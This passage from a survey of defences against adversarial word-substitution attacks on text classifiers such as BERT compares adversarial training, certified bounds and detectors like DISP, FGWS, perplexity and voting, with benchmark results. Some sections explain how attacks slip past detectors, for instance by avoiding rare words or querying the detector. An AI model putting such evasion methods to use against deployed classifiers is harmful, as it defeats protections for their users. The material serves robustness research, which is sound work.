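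*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences more fairly, testing them all on BERT under the same attacks. The attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG-News item or 10% in an IMDB review. The table gives accuracy (%) for some of the defences on clean texts and under attack by TextFooler.

| Defence | What it does | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
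|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | Adds attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | Shifts word embeddings slightly | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | Shifts them further | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| ASCC | Trains on the region between a word's synonyms | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| SAFER | Averages over copies with random synonyms | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
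| RanMASK | Averages over copies with hidden words | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |

Data augmentation roughly doubled accuracy under attack and barely reduced it on clean texts. It helped less on long texts, where the added examples cover a smaller share of the possible variants. On IMDB, accuracy against BERT-Attack rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data, instead of examples generated by an attack. The accuracy of a small convolutional network (a model that combines neighbouring words) under attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. In many of the remaining errors, the attacker had changed many words at once, and a few random copies are very unlikely to contain those combinations.

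### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A classifier begins by looking up a vector for each word, called its word embedding, and embeddings can change by small amounts even though words cannot. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to avoid the search altogether. If $s$ is the sequence of embeddings for a text, they shifted it by

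$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s;\theta),$$

which is a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label fastest. The network could have made these shifts harmless by learning enormous embeddings, so they kept the embeddings on a fixed scale. The method needs one extra gradient calculation per update and no attack on actual words.

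On IMDB, adversarial training cut the error rate of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant that only requires the prediction to stay the same after the shift can also learn from unlabelled reviews, and it cut the error rate to 5.91%. Training with random shifts of the labelled reviews cut it only to 7.20%. Adversarial training also changed what the network learned about words. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after ordinary training, because the two words appear in similar sentences, but only the nineteenth after adversarial training.

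These gains were all measured on clean text. A shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word, and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so Miyato and colleagues wrote that their training was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to transformers. Like PGD, it moves the embeddings in several gradient steps within a limit $\varepsilon$. Ordinary PGD training updates the weights using only the gradient at the final position, whereas FreeLB averages the weight gradients over all the steps. This takes almost no more computation than PGD, because the weight gradients come from the same backward passes that calculate how to move the embeddings. Each text thus serves as several slightly different training examples. With $K$ steps, an update takes $K$ forward and backward passes, where non-adversarial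 training takes one.

FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues tested robustness only against further shifts of the embeddings. They argued that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who must use real words, but this holds only if the embeddings of the substitute words lie within the limit on those shifts.

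Li and colleagues' results suggest that many do not. FreeLB protected against word substitution, and FreeLB++, which removes the limit on the size of the shifts and takes more steps, protected considerably more. On AG-News, FreeLB++ was most robust at 30 steps, where each update takes about thirty times as much computation as an ordinary one. Larger shifts did not help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG-News, accuracy was 43.9% with FreeLB and 41.8% with FreeLB++.

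### Cheaper attacks on real words

Yoo and Qi returned to attacks that use real words and made them fast enough to repeat during training. TextFooler finds the important words by rerunning the classifier with each word deleted in turn, which takes hundreds of runs for a long review. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "attacking to training"), ranks all the words with a single gradient calculation. It also checks similarity with a smaller network that needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

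A2T attacks the training data again before each epoch (one pass through the data) and stops once the number of altered texts reaches 20% of the dataset. Even with this limit, the process is slow. For the 20,000 IMDB training reviews, each of the three epochs requires at least 4,000 attacks, which take more than six hours at the speed above.

The table shows how often four other attacks succeeded against BERT before and after training with A2T. MR is a set of one-sentence film reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI.

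| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi conclude that adversarial training protects against attacks that were not used in the training. On IMDB it clearly does, although most TextFooler attacks still succeeded. On short texts the improvement is mostly a percentage point or two, which would make little difference to a user.

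Clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. When Yoo and Qi instead let a BERT language model propose the substitutes, clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. They attribute the drop to the substitutes, since a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. The altered text then enters the training data with the wrong label.

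The attacks used in adversarial training have since become faster. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), on CLIP's text encoder, describes a method called LEAF that attacks a batch of 128 sentences in 1.8 to 3.2 seconds. Two versions of an earlier attack took 15 and 118 seconds. Models trained with the different attacks had about the same accuracy.

### Training with certified bounds

Every method so far finds some bad alterations, but a better search might find others. Jia and colleagues sought a guarantee that covers all permitted substitutions at once. They used interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

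Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6). The first coordinate lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second between 0.1 and 0.6. If a unit in the next layer computes twice the first coordinate minus the second, its value is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. The three words give −0.1, 0.7 and 0. The interval contains all three values but is slightly wider than necessary, because no word combines a first coordinate of 0.2 with a second of 0.6.

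Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper bound $u$ on the loss. If the label is correct even in the worst case that the bounds allow, no combination of permitted substitutes can change it, and the text counts as certified. Training then minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \kappa\,u(x,y;\theta)$$

With this training, the convolutional network's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews rose from 7.9% to 75.0%. Jia and colleagues could certify 74.2% of the reviews, so a stronger search over the same substitutes could not have lowered that accuracy by more than a point. But clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and each epoch took two to four times as long. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

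*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports comparable clean accuracy with the same technique, so the technique need not reduce accuracy. Deeper networks are a harder problem because the intervals' excess width grows with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals become too loose to use on BERT.

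SAFER and RanMASK avoid this by treating the network as a closed box. They classify many randomly altered copies of a text and derive a guarantee from how consistent the answers are. The benchmark used 100 copies per AG-News item, so these methods need far more computation at inference than the others. When SAFER counted votes among the copies instead of averaging their scores, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues caution that this gain may not mean the classifier was more robust. Votes give the attacker no gradually falling score to follow, so the attack may have failed for lack of guidance.

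Most certificates also cover only the defender's own list of synonyms, and a real attacker will not disclose theirs. SAFER's accuracy with averaged scores was 46.6% when it had the attacker's list and 31.8% when it had to use a different one.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The belief that adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal inputs comes from work on images, where Zhu and colleagues cite losses of 10% to 15%. Results for text are mixed: training with shifted embeddings usually raised accuracy on normal inputs, A2T left it about the same, and ASCC and certified training lowered it.

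Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested a defence for toxicity classifiers that involves no retraining. It matched or outperformed adversarial training on Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, but data augmentation worked better on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

The method switches off one of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, this raised accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments by 70 points and reportedly lowered accuracy on clean ones by at most 0.6 points. But in the paper's own test on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off the same head lowered clean accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. The head mainly detects toxicity, and at least three quarters of the attacked comments were harmless ones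 that the model had wrongly labelled toxic. A model that labels fewer comments toxic would therefore classify many of these correctly without being any more robust.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, give the clearest evidence that adversarial training need not make a model worse at its ordinary task. They studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, such as those that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant text outscores a relevant one. During training, they penalised the model whenever an altered text scored higher than its original. Training on a combination of misspellings, word swaps, embedding shifts and inserted sentences made the models both more robust and better at their ordinary task. However, they report that earlier work on embedding shifts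 in chatbots found a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

Their other main finding was that training on word swaps or embedding shifts gave little protection against inserted text, which required its own training examples. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is if the test attack stops too early, and they ran theirs for up to 512 steps.

### Training and detection compared

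| | Adversarial training | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The classifier's weights | Usually nothing in the classifier |
| Attack examples | Needed for data augmentation and A2T, but not for embedding shifts | Needed by some detectors, while others use only clean texts |
| What the user receives | A label | An alarm, and a decision about what to do next |
| Unseen attacks | Partial protection, weakest for a different type of change | Varies widely with the attack |
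| Cost per input | None, except for methods that average many copies | From one distance calculation to many extra runs |
| Typical failure | A wrong label with no warning | A missed attack, or a false alarm on a clean text |

The usual argument for detection is that it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean text and works against any attack. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) make this argument for their own detector in *CASN*. The accuracy claim is true only of the classifier. At the 10% false positive rate that Yoo and colleagues used to compare detectors, one clean text in ten loses its automatic label, a larger loss than the 8 points of accuracy lost to certified training on IMDB.

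Calling a detector attack-agnostic can mean that it was built without attack examples, or that it works equally well on all attacks. Many detectors are not attack-agnostic in the first sense. Feinman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used adversarial images to weight their scores, and some text detectors are classifiers trained to tell attacked texts from clean ones.

Detectors fitted only to clean texts pass the first test but can still fail the second. Bao and colleagues ran Yoo and colleagues' density-based detector on AG-News items and found an AUC of 92.3% against TextFooler but 67.0% against TF-adjusted, a stricter version of the same attack. These figures include attacks that failed to change the label, as most TF-adjusted attacks do, so part of the gap may come from texts that barely changed. Still, a detector's performance can depend on the attack as much as a trained classifier's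 does, even if the detector has never seen an attack.

Published numbers for the two defences are also hard to compare, because researchers usually test detectors on a fixed set of attacked texts. This is an easier test than a new attack aimed at the defended model. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, a BERT trained with A2T correctly labelled 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, but TextFooler succeeded 66% of the time when it could search again with the new model as its target.

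Adversarial training may also make detection harder. In Yoo and Qi's tests, A2T moved BERT's representation of an altered text closer to that of the original. This helps the classifier give both texts the same label, but it may make the altered text harder to spot for a detector that looks for unusual representations.

### Detecting first and correcting afterwards

A hybrid defence uses a detector to choose which texts to repair, so the user still receives a label. DISP, an early example, predicts which words an attacker has changed and uses the context to restore their embeddings.

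Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, note that methods of this kind may struggle with misspellings and with attacks on whole sentences. Their own method, RAPID, repairs a text by attacking it again. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier together with a detector, using clean texts and texts altered by BAE, PWWS and TextFooler.
2. If the detector does not flag a new text, return the classifier's label.
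3. If it does, assume that the label is false and run PWWS to find synonym changes that make the classifier abandon it.
4. Produce three such versions and return the label of the one whose representation is most similar to the others.

RAPID's first step changes the classifier and includes adversarial training, so the method is both proactive and reactive. Its detector flags only about 2% of clean texts, and the compute-heavy repair runs only on flagged texts.

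On the short film reviews of SST-2, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from about 92% to 16%, and RAPID restored it to 90%. Three earlier methods, including DISP, reached 37% to 42%. RAPID repaired over 98% of the texts that the detector caught on the two datasets with two labels, where any change to a wrong label makes it right. Changing the label also introduces an error when the detector flags a text that the classifier had already got right. The results on news items with four labels (about 96%) and questions with ten (92% to 96%) are better evidence that the repair recovers the original meaning.

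The detector is the weak point. It caught about 94% of the SST-2 texts altered by TextFooler, which it had trained on, but on each of the four datasets it caught only 60% to 65% of the texts altered by CLARE, an unfamiliar attack. Under CLARE, accuracy on SST-2 after repair was only 65%. The detector also missed many texts altered by a familiar attack, catching just 58% of the news items altered by BAE. Yang and Li suggest adding CLARE to the training data, but the detector would then depend on known attacks, as data augmentation does.

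## Why detection for text came later, and the word-based detectors of 2019–2021

The image detectors based on hidden layers appeared in 2017 and 2018, but comparable detectors for transformer text classifiers followed only in 2022. In the meantime, text detectors relied on spelling and vocabulary, or on how the classifier's answer changed when some words changed. They did not compare the classifier's representation of a text with its representations of the training data.

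### How large the gap was

The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 47 papers on adversarial text. One specialised in defence, three dealt with testing and verification, and the other 43 were about attacks. Defence was slightly more common than this count suggests, because some of the attack papers also tried a simple defence, such as a spell-checker.

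Several researchers overstated the lack of earlier defenses for text. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, presented their method, DISP, as the first to block attacks on text without retraining the model. Four months earlier, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, had described a spelling corrector that also works without retraining the classifier. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, knew of no real detector for text apart from spell-checkers, although DISP had been published more than two years earlier.

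Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) introduced frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. Liu and colleagues call FGWS the only reactive defence for text, although they describe DISP in the sentence before and use it as a baseline. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) published a detector that needs no training. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) still calls the density-based detector of Yoo and colleagues the only one that needs no training.

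Yoo and colleagues give a fairer account, writing that "few efforts" had gone into detection and listing five earlier methods, three of which appear below. Before 2022 there was no text detector of the kind that Feinman, Ma, Lee and their colleagues had built for images. DISP uses vectors from BERT, but they come from a separate BERT trained to spot altered words, not from the classifier under attack.

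### Proposed causes

Zhou and colleagues argue that image defences do not carry over to text because text consists of separate words. Some image defences look for unusual differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and words have nothing comparable. This explains the problem well for defences that work on pixels, but much less well for detectors that work on hidden layers, where texts and images are both lists of numbers.

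Liu and colleagues make a version of the argument that does concern hidden layers. An image attack changes the network's numerical input directly, whereas a text attack swaps words and changes their vectors only indirectly. Since these vectors capture meaning imperfectly, an altered text may not end up unusually far from the training texts. They gave this as a reason to expect detection to be difficult, but did not measure it separately. Later results give the argument some support, since local intrinsic dimensionality was less accurate on text than on images, and the covariance matrices of transformer representations are hard to invert reliably. Even so, a nearly unchanged version of the Mahalanobis detector outperformed FGWS in most of Yoo and colleagues' tests. Researchers could have run much the same experiment in 2019, when both BERT and the IMDB reviews were available.

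The lack of an agreed measure of the size of a change is better documented. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey why the usual image measures fail on text. For example, counting the changed words treats a faithful synonym and an opposite alike. Their table of ten attacks on classifiers lists no similarity measure for four of them, and the rest use edit distance, various distances between word vectors, or a combination. Nobody has measured whether this delayed work on detection. A detector can work without knowing the size of a change, but a careful experiment may need it. For example, Feinman and colleagues added harmless noise of the same size as the attack to images, but there is no obvious way to do this with text.

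Liu and colleagues add that attacks on characters, words, phrases and whole sentences are harder to detect as a group. They don't test this claim, but it is consistent with the early detectors' results, in which a signal that worked for one kind of change often failed for another.

The survey's count shows that research effort went into attacks, but this describes the lag more than it explains it. Timing may account for part of the lag, since BERT and the main attacks on it date from 2018 to 2020. When the image detectors came out, there were few strong text attacks to detect, and none on transformers like BERT.

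Producing altered texts for testing also takes a lot of computation. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to generate 5,000 altered IMDB reviews with the TF-adjusted attack, or about 32 seconds per review. In a later benchmark with nine attacks, Colombo and colleagues found that the attacks queried the classifier about 800 times per text on average. At that rate, 5,000 texts take about four million runs of the classifier, whereas FGSM alters an image with a single gradient calculation.

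The work needed to generate altered texts did limit experiments. Mozes and colleagues attacked 2,000 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, and Wang, Xiong and He attacked 1,000 texts from each of their datasets. Yoo and colleagues released their altered texts so that others would not have to generate them again, as did Colombo and colleagues. But this work is unlikely to explain a delay of several years, because the researchers who designed attacks had to do it too.

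Finally, text offered signals that were easier to use than hidden layers. Many attacks leave misspellings or oddly rare words, which a defender can look for without examining the classifier's internals. The experiments below show that both signals can detect some attacks. These signals may have drawn attention away from hidden layers, but this is a guess based on the order in which the papers appeared.

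### Spelling correction

The simplest detector is a spell-checker. Gao and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf one on the output of their own DeepWordBug attack in 2018. A spell-checker misses every attack that uses real words, including misspellings that happen to form other words. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, adding one letter to a description of a film as "moviemaking at its best" changes it to "at its beast", and swapping two letters changes it to "at its bets".

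A checker also flags unusual spellings that no attacker introduced. When Zhou and colleagues ran one on attacked IMDB reviews, it flagged 59% of the altered words, but only 2.7% of the words it flagged had been altered.

Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that processes text before it reaches the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network takes these representations in sequence and predicts the intended words, which are passed to the classifier in place of the original text. If the network does not recognise a word, a second network with a larger vocabulary predicts it instead. Together, the two networks got 6.9% of words wrong on heavily misspelled film reviews, compared with 11.2% for the best free spell-checker they found.

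They tested it on a BERT classifier that labelled 90.3% of short film reviews correctly. An attacker making the most damaging single-character edit cut its accuracy to 45.8%, and the corrector restored it to 75%. The table shows accuracy (%) by type of edit.

| One-character edit | With adversarial training | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two letters | 69.2 | 88.3 |
| Dropping a letter | 63.6 | 81.1 |
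| Adding a letter | 50.0 | 78.0 |

Swaps do the least damage because they don't change the corrector's input. The test also suits the method because the attacker could edit only the inner letters of words, and the corrector relies on the first and last letters being right.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that a more accurate corrector does not always protect the classifier better. An attacker can try many misspellings, and each different corrected text they produce is another chance to fool the classifier. They call the share of distinct results the corrector's sensitivity. If 200 misspelled versions of a review lead to only 10 different corrected texts, the sensitivity is 5%, and the attacker has 10 options instead of 200. A corrector that replaces every unknown word with "a" makes more mistakes than one that guesses the word, but it gives the attacker fewer options.

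Yoo and colleagues count this method as a detector, although it corrects texts without flagging them. An operator could flag every text it corrects, but that would also flag texts with ordinary typing errors.

### Labelling and restoring altered words

DISP, short for "learning to discriminate perturbations", covers both misspellings and replaced words. It works in three steps:

1. A BERT model computes a vector for every token, and a logistic regression uses it to label the token as altered or unaltered.
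2. For each token labelled as altered, a second BERT model sees the two tokens on either side, with the suspicious one hidden, and predicts the word embedding that belongs in the gap.
3. A search finds the real word with the nearest embedding and puts it into the text, which then goes to the unchanged classifier.

The first model must be trained on examples of attacks. Zhou and colleagues used three kinds of misspelling and two kinds of word replacement, which swapped a word for either a random word or one of its ten nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space. The table gives the F1 score (%) for finding the altered words.

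| | SST-2, spell-checker | SST-2, DISP | IMDB, spell-checker | IMDB, DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added letter | 65.9 | 92.8 | 8.2 | 65.2 |
| Random word | 16.7 | 73.3 | 1.6 | 44.5 |
| Neighbouring word | 15.5 | 51.5 | 1.2 | 20.4 |

DISP did better in every case, but its score fell as the substitutes became more plausible. On long reviews, it could hardly find neighbouring words, the substitutes most similar to the synonyms that TextFooler and PWWS use.

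DISP raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked SST-2 reviews from 63.5% to 80.8%, compared with 92.3% on clean reviews. To find the source of the remaining errors, Zhou and colleagues restored the original word wherever DISP had flagged a token, which raised accuracy only to 84.3%. About 8 of the missing 11.5 percentage points were therefore due to alterations that DISP had not found, and the rest to poor replacements. Running a spell-checker first raised accuracy to 85.0% without using the original words.

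DISP can choose the wrong replacements. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", it replaced the misspelled words with "painfully", "silly" and "one", and the classifier labelled the favourable review negative. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", only the misspelled word expresses the opinion. The context gave no clue to that word, and DISP replaced it with "that".

The attacks in these tests were also weak. For each text, Zhou and colleagues generated 50 altered versions and used one that changed the classifier's label, if any did. This lowered accuracy on IMDB from 94.3% to 85.7%, a far smaller drop than TextFooler causes.

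### Rare words

Mozes and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. They took the natural logarithm of each word's frequency in the training data and averaged it separately for the replaced words and their substitutes. The table shows these averages for IMDB reviews, converted back into counts. The genetic attack repeatedly combines and varies the most promising sets of synonyms. The random baseline picks the words to replace and their synonyms without using the classifier.

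| Attack on RoBERTa | Replaced words | All substitutes | Substitutes that occur in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | about 2,000 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Genetic | about 670 | about 40 | about 55 |
| PWWS | about 990 | about 80 | about 150 |

The gap is widest for the random baseline. Rarity is therefore mostly a by-product of using synonyms, since the synonyms of a common word tend to be less common. Rare words alone don't show that someone has fooled the classifier, because an ordinary reviewer with a large vocabulary could use them too. FGWS therefore also checks whether the rare words matter to the classifier's answer.

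Let $\phi(w)$ be the logarithm of word $w$'s frequency in the training data, and $f(X)_y$ the classifier's probability for label $y$ given text $X$. The method uses two thresholds, $\delta$ for rarity and $\gamma$ for the fall in confidence.

1. Mark every word in $X$ with $\phi(w) < \delta$ as rare.
2. For each rare word, collect its synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbours in a space of word embeddings (six for IMDB, eight for SST-2).
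3. Replace the rare word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself. Call the new text $X'$.
4. Let $y$ be the label that the classifier gives to $X$. Flag $X$ as adversarial if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma.$$

Mozes and colleagues illustrate this with a short review, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labels positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes it to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labels negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS finds "impertinent" and "odoriferous" rare and replaces them with "smart" and "sweet". This happens to restore the original exactly, and the probability of "negative" falls from 56.3% to 0.1%. FGWS therefore flags the review for any $\gamma$ below 0.562, the size of this drop. DISP changes "a impertinent" to "the little"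 and leaves "odoriferous" in place, which is still enough to restore the positive label.

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. They tried eleven values for $\delta$ and kept the one that worked best on texts from a simple synonym attack. FGWS therefore needs some adversarial examples, although it trains no model. The next table compares the share of adversarial texts that the two detectors caught, with RoBERTa as the victim model.

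| TPR (%) | DISP | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic attack | 70.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| SST-2, genetic attack | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 59.6 | 65.6 |

FGWS and DISP both had false positive rates of about 9% on IMDB and 12% on SST-2. FGWS was clearly better on long reviews and about as good as DISP on short ones under the genetic attack. Its success depended on word frequency. When Mozes and colleagues instead replaced only unknown words, with random synonyms, the F1 score against PWWS on IMDB fell from 83.9% to 45.4% for a small convolutional network.

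FGWS does not handle misspellings, and an attacker could try to avoid rare words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks then succeeded much less often because fewer substitutes were available.

### Perplexity

A language model can judge whether a whole text reads naturally. GPT-2, a model that predicts each word from the ones before it, gives every word $w_i$ a probability. The perplexity of a text with $n$ words is

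$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity is 50. An out-of-place synonym has a low probability, so it raises the perplexity. A detector based on perplexity needs no attack examples and no access to the classifier, but it cannot determine whether an odd word affects the classifier's decision.

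Colombo and colleagues tested the same sum without dividing by $n$, so their score also rises with text length. Averaged over three datasets and nine attacks on BERT, it had an AUC of 76.1%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of adversarial texts, it wrongly flagged 58.4% of clean ones. It did comparatively well against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings are very improbable words.

### Attacks that use ordinary words

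The benchmark Yoo and colleagues built for their density-based detector shows how much both signals depend on the attack. The table gives AUC (%) with BERT as the victim model.

| | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, FGWS | 87.1 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 78.4 |
| IMDB, perplexity | 76.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| AG-News, FGWS | 84.2 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| AG-News, perplexity | 91.0 | 89.5 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
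| SST-2, FGWS | 73.6 | 86.7 | 60.3 | not tested |
| SST-2, perplexity | 73.1 | 73.4 | 67.0 | not tested |

FGWS did best against PWWS, one of the attacks Mozes and colleagues used to develop it. FGWS and PWWS both use WordNet, which lists rare words like "odoriferous" next to "sweet", so FGWS can undo such changes. BAE's substitutes aren't necessarily rare, and FGWS's AUC was about 20 percentage points lower against BAE on both IMDB and AG-News. FGWS also did badly against TF-adjusted. Yoo and colleagues attribute both results to its reliance on rare words.

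Perplexity has the same weakness, since BAE's substitutes come from a language model and another language model is likely to give them high probability. But perplexity did better than FGWS against three of the four attacks on AG-News, possibly because professionally edited news has a more regular style than film reviews, so an odd word stands out more.

One advantage of FGWS is not apparent from the AUC figures. On IMDB reviews altered by BAE, its AUC was only 3.6 points higher than perplexity's. But at a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 62.1% of the adversarial texts, while perplexity caught 27.0%.

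Avoiding rare words makes attacks less successful. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, BAE fooled an ordinary BERT less often than PWWS did on every dataset. Mozes and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded less often when restricted to equally frequent words.

### Voting and disagreement

Two other detectors look for instability in the classifier's predictions and do not depend on rare words. Dong and colleagues compare the predictions of two classifiers trained for the same task. They compare the probabilities as well as the labels, because between 20% and 55% of the texts that fooled one of their models also fooled the other.

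In one of their examples, an attack rewrote a favourable review as "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". Both models labelled it negative, one with 97% confidence and the other with 68%. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the detector flagged the text even though the models agreed on the label.

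Wang, Xiong and He used only one classifier. They reasoned that an attacker's substitutes work as a combination, and that random changes would break it. When they hid 40% of the words in clean news items at random, a convolutional network still labelled over 90% of them correctly. Hiding words in the same way restored the correct label for about half of the items that TextFooler had altered.

Their detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote, replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them, which preserves more of the meaning. It makes 25 copies of a text, replaces 60% to 80% of the words in each, excluding very common words, and adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the one the classifier gave the original text, the detector flags the text and returns the new label.

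The method's average F1 score across five synonym attacks on BERT was 96.5% on IMDB, compared with 91.8% for FGWS and 79.6% for DISP. On AG-News the scores were 92.1%, 87.1% and 78.9%. It needs 25 extra runs of the classifier for every text, clean or not. The method needs no training, but Wang, Xiong and He chose its settings partly by testing on attacked news items.

They also let the attacker query the detector while searching for substitutes, with a convolutional network on AG-News as the victim. Under PWWS, the network's accuracy was 37.1% without a defence and 45.4% with FGWS, down from 75.8% when the attacker ignored FGWS. They suggest that the attacker kept to common words. With voting, accuracy was 81.4%, slightly below the 85.1% against the ordinary attack. Part of this resistance may come from the random copies, which change the answer the attacker gets each time and make the search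 harder. An attacker who averaged over many queries might do better.

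## Nearest-neighbour and local-dimension detectors for transformers, 2022

In May 2022 Liu and colleagues published two detectors that, like the image detectors of 2017 and 2018, use only the input's learned representations. Neither replaces words to see how the classifier's output changes. One adapts local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to BERT. The other, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), uses representations from four different models to measure how far a text lies from its nearest neighbour in the training data.

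### One dimension estimate per layer

Liu and colleagues chose LID because it carried over to text almost unchanged. In each of BERT's 12 layers, adapted LID takes the text's vector for the classification marker, finds the $k$ nearest marker vectors of training texts and puts their distances into the same formula that Ma and colleagues used for images. This gives 12 estimates, which logistic regression combines into a probability:

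$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\,\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}_\ell(x)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b$ come from training on clean and altered texts. Liu and colleagues tried every even value of $k$ from 10 to 40, as well as 100 and 1,000.

The marker's vector is a natural choice in the last layer because the classifier bases its label on it. The choice is less obvious in the lower layers, where the vector affects the label only through the layers above.

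Each point in these detectors represents a whole text, and this choice matters. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes a version that treats each word as a point and the other words in the same prompt as its neighbours. Averaging the results over a prompt's words did not help detect adversarial prompts, because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and very common words.

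### Distances in four models

MDRE makes an assumption similar to that of Feinman and colleagues. Texts with the same predicted label should lie close together, and an attack moves a text out of its own group into another, where it fits badly. The attacked text should therefore be further from the nearest training text with its new label than a clean text is from the nearest training text with its label.

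Since a single model's vectors might not show this difference clearly enough in text, Liu and colleagues measured the distance in four differently trained models and combined the results. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they used XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders, and BART, which learns to restore damaged text. Liu's 2021 master's thesis, *Detecting adversarial examples of text* (Liu, 2022), had already combined representations from several transformers.

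The procedure for a new text $x$ is as follows:

1. Record the label that the victim classifier $f$ gives to $x$, and select the training texts $x_i$ to which it gives the same label.
2. In each model $j$, compute the representation $h_j$ of $x$ and of the selected training texts.
3. Take the distance to the nearest of them:

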